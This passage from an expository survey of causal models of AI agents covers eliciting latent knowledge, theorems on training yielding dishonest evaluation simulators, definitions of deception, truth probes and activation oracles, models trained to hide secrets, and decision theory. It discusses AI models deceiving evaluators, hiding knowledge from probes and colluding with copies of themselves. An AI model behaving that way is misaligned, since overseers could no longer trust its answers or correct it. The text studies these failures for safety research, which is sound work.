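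Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observers can rule out a decision. In a case like this one, observers can do so if the best result the agent could expect from the decision is worse than the worst it could expect from some alternative. If 80% of patients naturally had Z = 1, with the same success rates among them, the range would be 80% to 100% for treatment 1 and 40% to 60% for treatment 0. Observers could then rule out treatment 0. Prediction therefore works best for shifts that make common situations more common, and worst for the unfamiliar situations that safety tests can't easily cover. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent believes its decisions to be fair or harmful.

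This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires knowing the agent's policy under a great many shifts. Developers can recover an agent's model by putting the agent through those shifts in a simulator, but not by observing it in only one environment.

### Variables, feedback and the cost of experiments

The result of the procedure for finding agents depends on which variables the modeler includes. If the modeler leaves the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the policy still responds to the ice, and the mouse's position becomes the last variable in the chain. The procedure then labels position a utility, as if the mouse liked being on the right. If the modeler leaves out a decision, the procedure instead labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. Kenton and colleagues accept that these labels are relative to the choice of variables. They advise modelers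 to use only variables and rules that they know how to measure and intervene on.

Some natural choices of variables include no node for the agent. For example, if the variables in a simulated world are the colours of its squares, no single node represents an agent, such as a mouse, that moves from square to square. Representing the mouse requires more abstract variables, such as its position, which are difficult to learn from raw data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found it practically intractable to learn robust causal representations from correlated low-level sensors with a limited number of interventions.

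Ordinary variables must form a graph without cycles, but feedback often creates cycles among mechanism nodes, since each of two players may adapt to the other's policy. The equations can then have several solutions. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or the football. Three pairs of policies are stable, so the model doesn't determine what would happen after an intervention. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) shows that d-separation can give wrong answers for systems that have settled into an equilibrium with feedback. In one class of linear systems observed through unknown sensors, passive data contain no information about which variables affect which. Recovering the full structure requires intervening on all the variables, or all but one.

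The graph may also change over time. Jørgensen and colleagues' models describe agents that have finished adapting to one another, whereas systems that learn at the same time can cycle indefinitely. An intervention can change the rule for an existing variable, but Richens and Everitt note that it doesn't naturally represent adding or removing variables. An analyst would need a new graph if an AI system gained access to a new tool or started dealing with another AI system.

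Even with the right variables, the experiments take a lot of work. The mouse has three variables and three rules, which gives 30 ordered pairs to test. A system with 20 variables and 20 rules has 1,560, and each pair needs tests with the other nodes held at many different values. More efficient search methods exist, and designers can skip the pairs they already understand. But for a frozen model, testing how the policy responds to a new rule means training the model again. Some of the interventions are also impossible outside a simulator. For example, testing whether a recommender adapts to the way posts influence opinions would require changing how its users' opinions respond to posts.

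It takes fewer resources to change what a model believes about its environment, as Højmark and colleagues did with invented documents about the grader. Their result is evidence for an arrow from the reward rule to the model's policy, but they had to train two copies of the model further to test that one arrow.

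## A question-answering system trained on human feedback

Developers often can't infer what a system believes by watching it in one environment, but they could ask it. This works only if the system answers honestly, even when nobody can check the answer. The problem of training such a system is named after *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem with causal influence diagrams and proves that rewarding correct answers may produce a dishonest system, even if the training feedback contains no mistakes.

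Christiano and colleagues describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of these videos the diamond appears safe only because a thief has tampered with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to predict such a video correctly. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple break-ins where people know the right answer.

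Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator reports where the predictor places the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person.

### No arrow from the truth to the reward

Friedl and colleagues apply the same idea to a system that labels code snippets as correct or flawed, with an engineer checking the labels. Let Y be whether a snippet is actually correct, X its text, D the system's label and E the engineer's verdict. The reward U is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

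```
 (Y) ──→ (X) ──────→ (E)
          ┊           │
          ↓           ↓
         [D] ──────→ <U>
```

The graph has an arrow from Y to X because a programmer's mistake changes the text. It has no arrow from Y to U because the developers compute the reward with a program, and they can give that program only the information they have. If nobody has noticed a flaw, they cannot input that the snippet is flawed. Y can affect the reward only through the text X, which influences both the system's answer and the engineer's verdict. The verdict alone determines which answer earns the reward.

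In this diagram, X d-separates Y from U, so by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the truth has no value of information for a system that can already read the snippet. Knowing whether the code was flawed would not help the system earn more reward, because the reward depends on what the engineer will say.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Friedl and colleagues define truthfulness by the true causal model of the environment and honesty by the agent's own model. An answer D = y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the value the agent considers most likely given what it observes:

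P_agent(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, a referee who trusts them will sometimes repeat their mistakes. The referee is then honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who has perfect linesmen but wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, and so overrules a correct call. Better training could correct the suspicious referee's model, but it could not give the trusting referee the missing information.

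Honesty and truthfulness coincide when an agent has both enough information and a good enough model. The agent has enough information when its observations leave only one possible value of Y. To show when its model is good enough, Friedl and colleagues use the theorem that robust agents learn causal models. As an agent's regret approaches zero, so do the errors in its probabilities. Once these errors are below one half, the agent gives the true value a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct and its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

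This suggests that developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers. With an infallible judge, the incentive would be right even for the trusting referee, whose best policy is to report their best guess. The definition of honesty is fairly weak, though, because a system that gives a snippet a 51% chance of being correct counts as honest if it answers "correct" without mentioning its doubts.

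### A hundred hidden flaws

Friedl and colleagues give no numbers for the code example, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the training set has 1,000 easy snippets, all of which the engineer judges correctly. After training, the system labels 100 snippets whose subtle flaws it can detect but the engineer can't. An honest system reports what it believes about the code. An evaluation simulator (Friedl and colleagues' general term for a human simulator) predicts the engineer's verdict.

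| System | Right on the easy snippets | Right on the hidden flaws | Agrees with the engineer on the hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The two systems receive the same reward in training. A million more easy snippets would not distinguish them, because both would label every one correctly.

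Adding the difficult snippets to the training set would make things worse if the engineer graded them. The honest system would then score 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%, and the simulator would score 100%. Theorem 5.1 covers this case. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every distribution considered, which here means the training distributions.

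An agent can learn to exploit an evaluator's mistake if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer misses a certain type of flaw 40% of the time, unpredictably. Answering "flawed" still matches the verdict 60% of the time, so the honest answer earns more reward on average. If the engineer misses the flaw 60% of the time, answering "correct" earns more. Developers can therefore tolerate a good deal of random error, but the system will learn to repeat mistakes the engineer makes consistently.

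### Goal misgeneralization

Developers who leave out the difficult snippets have to hope that honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones. It may not, because of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, such an agent is optimal for the training objective on every training distribution, but on some new distribution it is optimal for another objective and performs very badly on the original one.

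*The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a standard example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the right end and ignored the coin.

Theorem 5.2 applies this to honesty. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but would make some on another distribution. Suppose also that the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. The strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof takes four steps:

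1. Compare two objectives, one that rewards the most likely truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same policies are optimal for both objectives there.
3. An agent that maximises agreement everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it.
4. On the distribution where the evaluator makes mistakes, this agent repeats them.

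Researchers fixed the CoinRun agent by training it with coins in many places. Developers could similarly plant flaws in code and reward the system for finding them, even those the engineer would have missed. A system that simulated the engineer would lose reward. But the evaluator would be the engineer plus the record of planted flaws, and the theorem would still apply to any flaw that nobody knew how to plant.

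### How much depends on indifference

Theorem 5.2 depends almost entirely on the premise of indifference. If training may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, then it may produce a dishonest one, provided that a dishonest agent with perfect training performance exists. The same reasoning shows that training may produce a system that is honest about everything except code written after 2030. Few people would worry about that system, so the case for worrying about the evaluation simulator needs reasons to think it likely, which the theorem does not provide.

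Christiano and colleagues point out that people produce the training labels, so simulating a person is in a sense the correct way to predict the labels, and that any human error in them also favours the simulator. But they also find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already represents what is going on.

Real training methods favour some systems over others that perform equally well. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, may reach one such system more easily than another. Friedl and colleagues allow for this by calling a strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may produce either. A strategy that favours the better agent therefore falls outside the theorem only if the developers have good grounds for believing that it does so. The paper's abstract goes further than the theorem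 by ruling out every strategy that depends only on behaviour, since such a strategy could be known to favour honesty.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to create such a preference by penalising features of the human simulator:

- **Complexity.** A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But the human model has a fixed size. If the predictor is large enough, translation becomes the more complex task.
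- **Computation.** A translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a simulator has to reason through the scene again. This advantage disappears if the human reasoning is cheap to reproduce.
- **Inconsistency.** Two break-ins may be nearly identical except that the tampering is visible in only one of them. A simulator would report tampering only in that one, which might give it away. However, a bad reporter could also learn to keep its stories consistent.

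These counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can conceive of a single case where it fails. The counterexamples don't show that the penalties would fail on real networks. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead proposes a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Questions to the system are worded differently depending on whether they ask if something is true or if a person would say it, a distinction that the engineer's feedback doesn't make. The system must also state the hidden variables behind a prediction as sentences with probabilities, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. The paper calls this a partial mitigation because it covers only knowledge that the system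 can put into words. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems without goals. Anyone relying on the design therefore still needs a reason to expect that the system will keep the two questions apart on topics where no training data did so.

### Shared variables and other limits

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true model and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Christiano and colleagues consider cases where these assumptions fail. A predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks about whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's pack. The reporter can still translate between the two by searching the points for the diamond and checking which description fits. But another predictor might have no variables from which anyone could recover the idea of a diamond.

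In *ARC's first technical report*, which announced Christiano and colleagues' work, the Alignment Research Center describes learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's as the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues leave out this mapping problem and concede that it may be hard even to define an honest answer about something that doesn't exist in the agent's model. Their theorem therefore shows that a problem remains even if the mapping problem is assumed to be solved.

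The analysis also covers only questions about the values of variables, not about what causes what. The evaluator in the model always gives the best guess its information allows, whereas a real engineer may reason badly. The theorem that equates honesty with truthfulness assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing else that the reward depends on. This assumption would fail if, for example, the developers based the reward on how well the code ran after people had acted on the answer.

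### Dishonesty without deception

In the diagram above, the evaluation simulator is dishonest but doesn't deceive the engineer. Ward and colleagues defined deception for causal graphs with several agents in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. One agent deceives another about a statement under three conditions:

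- The deceiver intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
- The other agent believes the statement, and it is false.
- The deceiver does not believe it.

Under this definition, an agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would act differently after observing that the statement was false. As in the recommender example, an agent intends an outcome if another policy that brought about the same outcome would do equally well.

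Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller, who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, decides whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this decision but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only after a retreat.

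A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. If the opponent were certain not to attack, retreating would be worth 3, so the weak signaller defends to prevent the attack. The opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because the opponent holds back, as it would after observing strength, and would attack after observing weakness. The signaller doesn't believe it is strong, so this counts as deception. By the same test, however, the signaller doesn't believe it is weak either, since it defends whether it is strong or weak. A behavioural definition can't identify a belief that doesn't affect what an agent does, whereas Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty refers directly to the agent's model.

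The diagram has no directed path from the code-checking system's answer (D) to the engineer's verdict (E), so by the graphical criterion for intention, the system can't intend to mislead the engineer. This changes if the engineer reads the system's explanation before giving a verdict. The diagram then has an arrow from D to E, and the system could get more reward by persuading the engineer that flawed code is correct.

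Sahbane and colleagues tried two remedies in simple simulations. A path-specific objective removed the signaller's influence on its opponent, and the signaller learned to be honest in the war game. In a second game, the signaller could earn reward only by telling its opponent a number, so with the path removed it learned nothing. The other remedy, a shield, tests every improved policy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones. The shield led to the best honest policy in both games, but it has to start from an honest policy and check every possible situation.

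*The Reasons that Agents Act* tests for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the original CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. In one of the paper's early tests on GPT-4, the model told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help instead of treating themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin, which is evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help.

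In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The more likely explanation is that the added sentence showed the model what the text was about, although the test, taken literally, implies that the model had intended to teach the user. The intervention therefore changed more than one variable, as it did for the person who learns that his money is stolen.

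### Reading beliefs from activations

Theorem 5.2 does not cover a reward that depends on a model's internal states, because two systems that give the same answers could then earn different rewards. Researchers usually read these states with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Bürger and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, probes on the middle layers predicted truth best.

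A probe trained on human labels has the same ambiguity as the reporter in the vault. For statements that people can check, what people believe matches what is true, so a probe could learn to detect either. A probe is much simpler than a language model, which limits what it can learn, but we can't tell from this whether it has learned to detect truth or human belief.

Probes can still reveal information that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a forecasting model by removing a news article from its prompt or adding distracting material. Over 1,792 cases, changes in the forecast had a correlation of 0.565 with changes in a probe's output and 0.215 with changes in the written reasoning. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, and the probe's output moved in the right direction in 78.5% of them.

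*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared a model that lies with a "fanatic" that produces rationalisations for its behaviour. A probe that read each model's activations after it had written its own response always detected the liar but never detected the fanatic. If the fanatic believes its rationalisations, it is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, and even a perfect lie detector would pass it. Developers would need another way to find out that its beliefs were wrong.

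To test methods for finding hidden knowledge, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In the most effective methods, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue. This often revealed the secret and didn't require looking inside the model.

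*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the secret-keeping models, these oracles did better than all earlier methods that read a model's internals, and on two of three tasks they matched or beat the best methods that don't. But an oracle is itself a trained question-answering system, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, which might include the ones an auditor is looking for.

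*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that avoids human labels. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, training rewards the pair for how closely the reconstruction matches the original. No evaluator's opinion enters the reward, so the models have no evaluator to simulate. However, the reward requires only that the description be useful to the second model, not that it be true as a person would read it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* discusses a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but the study does not call it false, because nobody can rule out that it reflects something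 in the model's computation.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as part of the reward to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked a sample of claims and corrections, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict its judgments. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the retractions and corrections. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from changes in how the trained model wrote, and the rest came from having it correct itself during or after writing.

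The experiment also showed that Gemma's activations contained information that it could not express in words. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 possible corrections or retractions, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they asked Gemma to grade itself and used the scores it wrote.

Training against a probe could teach a model to hide what the probe detects, much as penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to cheat without saying so. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, so the trained model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. But the reward again depends only on what the model writes, so Theorem 5.2 applies, with the frozen copy and its probes as the evaluator. The theorem would not apply to a reward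 based on the trained model's own activations, but such a reward would also encourage the model to disguise them. Prasad and colleagues found that Gemma learned to correct its claims instead of evading the probes, though they say this might change with more training.

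## Newcomb's problem and where to intervene

The incentive criteria for the recommender assume that an agent compares its options by intervening on its own decision. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should do this. Their main test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### One box or two

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Her past predictions were right 99% of the time, both for people who took one box and for people who took two.

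The act has no effect on the prediction, but the two are strongly correlated. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain the correlation with a mechanism node for the agent's policy, which is a common cause of the prediction and the act. In simplified form, their graph looks like this:

```
 {policy} ─────→ (prediction)
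    │                 │
    ↓                 ↓
  [act] ─────────→ <money>
```

An agent that conditions on its act treats taking one box as evidence of a one-box policy, and therefore of a full box:

E[money | one box] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

E[money | two boxes] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent that intervenes on its act deletes the arrow from the policy to the act, so the act carries no information about the prediction. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, then

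E[money | do(one box)] = p × $1,000,000

E[money | do(two boxes)] = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

When an agent intervenes on its policy, the arrows from the policy to the prediction and to the act both remain, so the prediction changes along with the act. The expected payoff is again $990,000 for a one-box policy and $11,000 for a two-box policy.

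Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, and causal decision theory intervenes on it. Intervening on the policy gives the same answer as functional decision theory, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed as an alternative to both. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% taking one.

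In the game with the prize and the frog, the model picked a box at random, so its choice was not evidence about the prize. In Newcomb's problem, the act is evidence about what the opaque box contains, and the dispute is about whether the agent should use that evidence when it decides. The predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance, because conditioning on the act favours taking only the opaque box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore think that such problems are fairly common, for example when employers predict whether their employees will be trustworthy. A predictor might even have an AI system's source code.

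### Which agents end up rich

Evidential agents usually leave with a million dollars and causal agents with a thousand. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a suitable predictor could make any theory look good. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this reply with an "alphabetical decision theory" of always choosing the option that comes first alphabetically. Its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded only them.

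Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how it decides. They call such problems fair, and they know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival. But they have no precise definition of fairness, and it isn't enough to require that outcomes depend only on what agents do. A game could punish anyone who acts as a copy of a particular agent that follows functional decision theory would, and that agent couldn't avoid the punishment.

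A causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box. In a version of the problem from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If it thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, it expects $501,000 without the contract. With the contract, the agent will take one box and the predictor will know this, so the agent will end up with $700,000 and it signs. An evidential agent expects $990,000 without the contract, so it doesn't sign.

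Yudkowsky and Soares think another case is more damaging. Death predicts perfectly whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and waits for him there. A causal agent in the man's place treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so whichever city it expects to choose, it prefers the other. One proposed solution leaves it roughly 50% confident in each destination, and it then evaluates both cities as if it had an even chance of surviving there. Suppose it can buy, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Choosing by coin would give it a real 50% chance of survival, but it declines because it calculates that it already has that chance without paying. The agent knows that it will die without the coin, so its mistake is in how it uses its beliefs.

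### The smoking lesion

Conditioning has its own problem case. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose everybody with the lesion smokes and nobody else does.

The smoking lesion problem has the same graph as Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of the policy and cancer in place of the prediction. Conditioning on the act again gives $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, while intervening on it again makes smoking better by $1,000. But here most people favor intervening, because refraining gives up a pleasure without lowering the risk of cancer.

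The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent can't both take one box and smoke. A functional agent does both, because the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent decides but the lesion doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a causal agent would treat the two problems differently if it could bind itself in advance. It would commit before the prediction to taking one box, since this would cause the predictor to fill the box, but would refuse to commit to not smoking, since this wouldn't change the lesion.

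Evidential decision theorists can reply with the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed. The lesion affects smoking only through the desire to smoke, so an agent that notices this desire in itself already has all the evidence about the lesion that smoking could provide. In the example, an agent with the desire has a 99% chance of cancer whether or not it smokes, so it expects $11,000 from smoking and $10,000 from refraining. Conditioning on the desire blocks the path from smoking back to the lesion, so conditioning on the act then gives the same answer as intervening on it.

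Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence and think the example itself is confused. It requires an agent that doesn't know its own desires. It also requires a population that doesn't follow evidential decision theory, because otherwise nobody would smoke and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

However, the tickle defence also applies to Newcomb's problem. Spohn (2012) explains in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that Eells assumed some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the agent's intention. An agent that knows its intention learns nothing more about this factor from its act, so it takes both boxes. Evidential decision theorists who accept the defence therefore reach the popular answer about smoking but miss out on the million in Newcomb's problem.

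Even perfect self-knowledge doesn't help an evidential agent in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. So among owners who get the letter, those who pay have no termites and those who refuse have them. An evidential agent therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays.

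Let t be the probability of termites. People whose policy is to pay lose t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 on average, and people whose policy is to refuse lose t × $1,000,000. Paying has no effect on whether there are termites, so agents that follow causal or functional decision theory both refuse.

### Is a decision an intervention?

In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), Pearl argues that an agent should maximise expected utility under do(x). If people instead conditioned on their acts, patients would avoid the doctor to reduce the probability that they were seriously ill. In *Causality* (2000), Pearl distinguishes an act from an action. An act, seen from outside, results from a person's beliefs and circumstances, so others can predict it and use it as evidence. An action, seen from inside, is an option the person is still considering, and it is not evidence of anything.

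Structural causal models, which Pearl believes have settled the debate, specify how to calculate the effects of an intervention, but they do not settle whether a predicted agent's decision is an intervention. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows while deliberating that somebody has already predicted its decision, so it has to consider that decision both as one it is still making and as one that has been predicted.

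In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek traced much of the dispute to whether the agent should condition on an event or on an action to bring it about. They argued that both sides can accept the same rule for maximising expected utility. Suppose the graph has a switch with an arrow into the act. When the switch is off, the policy determines the act. When it is set to "one box", the agent takes one box whatever its policy. Nothing else influences the switch, so conditioning on its setting gives the same probabilities as do(one box). An agent takes both boxes if it thinks it is operating the switch, and one box if it thinks its policy determines the act. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* defends the general claim that the probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

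The predictor's record makes it hard to believe in the switch. If earlier players had been operating it, the opaque box would have been full equally often for those who took one box and those who took two, but it was full for 99% of the first group and 1% of the second. An agent that regards its own decision as an intervention must therefore believe that it differs from all the earlier players. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related objection. In a drug trial, payment can lead people to take a pill regardless of how much they care about their health. The payment is part of the noise term for taking the pill, and an intervention is possible because the payment is independent of their concern for health. Schwarz doubts that a decision in Newcomb's problem can be a noise term like this, because the agent should be confident that the predictor foresaw it.

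In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern adopts Glymour and Meek's framework but criticizes both theories. Causal decision theorists can also do without the switch by holding the contents of the opaque box fixed, comparing the two acts for each possible content, and averaging the results. Taking both boxes still wins by $1,000. This argument assumes that a rational agent should not let its act change its beliefs about things the act can't affect, so part of the disagreement is about what is rational after all, and a better causal graph would not remove it.

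*Subjective Causality* (2024) gives the causal approach a different foundation by starting from a person's preferences among interventions. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility in some causal model, and one more axiom makes the model unique. But the theorem assumes that the options are interventions, so it can't show that the choice in Newcomb's problem is an intervention.

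### The decision as a common cause

In his 2012 paper, Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, although he had been a committed two-boxer from 1976 until a few years earlier. He separates the decision from the act that carries it out. If the decision comes early enough to influence the predictor, it is a common cause of the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box then causes the predictor to fill that box, so causal decision theory recommends this decision.

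Spohn finds this clearer in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks the intention, and by noon the scan is already over, so drinking seems pointless. But a person who really decides before midnight to drink causes both the reward and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth more than avoiding the sickness.

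The position of the decision in the graph also matters in the smoking problem. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, Spohn would smoke. But if the desire caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire and so would not smoke.

Timing is a difficulty for Spohn's account, because people in Newcomb's problem seem to decide in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn suggests that deliberating may reveal a commitment they already had, just as most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever thinking about it. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of the account. Intervening on the policy faces the same difficulty, since the predictor examined the policy before the agent reached the boxes. A causal decision theorist can say that the agent should have had a one-box policy but should take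 both boxes now.

### When the agent can see the million

In another version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box when it sees it full. Once an agent conditions on seeing the million, its choice provides no further evidence about the contents. Evidential and causal agents therefore both compare $1,001,000 for two boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and take both. The predictor foresees this, so they usually find the second box empty and average $11,000.

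A functional agent chooses a policy for both possible observations, without conditioning on what it sees: take only the second box if it is full, and take the $1,000 if it is empty. This policy earns $990,010 on average. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory "updateless" if it evaluates a policy without conditioning on the agent's observations.

The prediction in this version has to depend on the policy. If it depended on the act, an agent could take one box when the second was empty and both when it was full, and every prediction would be wrong. The graph would also contain a cycle, because the prediction and the act would affect each other.

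Everitt and colleagues modify the original Newcomb's problem by letting the agent first choose whether to look into the opaque box. An evidential agent expects $990,000 if it doesn't look, but only $501,000 if it does, because it knows that it would then take both boxes. It would pay to avoid looking, whereas a causal agent is indifferent.

Updateless agents also do badly in some situations. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so a functional agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, when paying would save it $999,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept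 this because such agents lose less on average, but anyone who thinks a choice should depend only on what can still happen will find it hard to accept.

### Intervening on the output of a computation

Functional decision theory also uses a different notion of cause, which matters in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Two agents with the same source code choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

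MacDermott and colleagues describe two ways to intervene on an agent's policy in the twin prisoner's dilemma. A physical intervention changes only that agent's program, so its twin stays the same and defecting is better. A logical intervention changes what the shared code computes wherever it runs, so both agents change together and cooperating is better. The table shows how five theories handle the three problems.

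| Theory | What the agent calculates | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U \| act, observations] | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | E[U \| do(act), observations] | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | E[U \| policy] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | E[U \| do(policy)], physical | One box | One box | Defect |
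| Functional | E[U \| do(policy)], logical | One box | One box | Cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues think the twin problem matters for AI because developers can copy an AI system's code. Some safety proposals have several AI systems police one another, but systems that reason like the cooperating agents in the table might collude instead.

Logical intervention has no agreed definition. A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent that imagines a different output is imagining something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what else would change if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. They would like an operator that takes any logical statement and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true, but they say it is not clear how to define one. Instead, they assume that the agent already has a graph of what depends on its function's output,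 and they apply Pearl's do-operator to that graph. They say that working out such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

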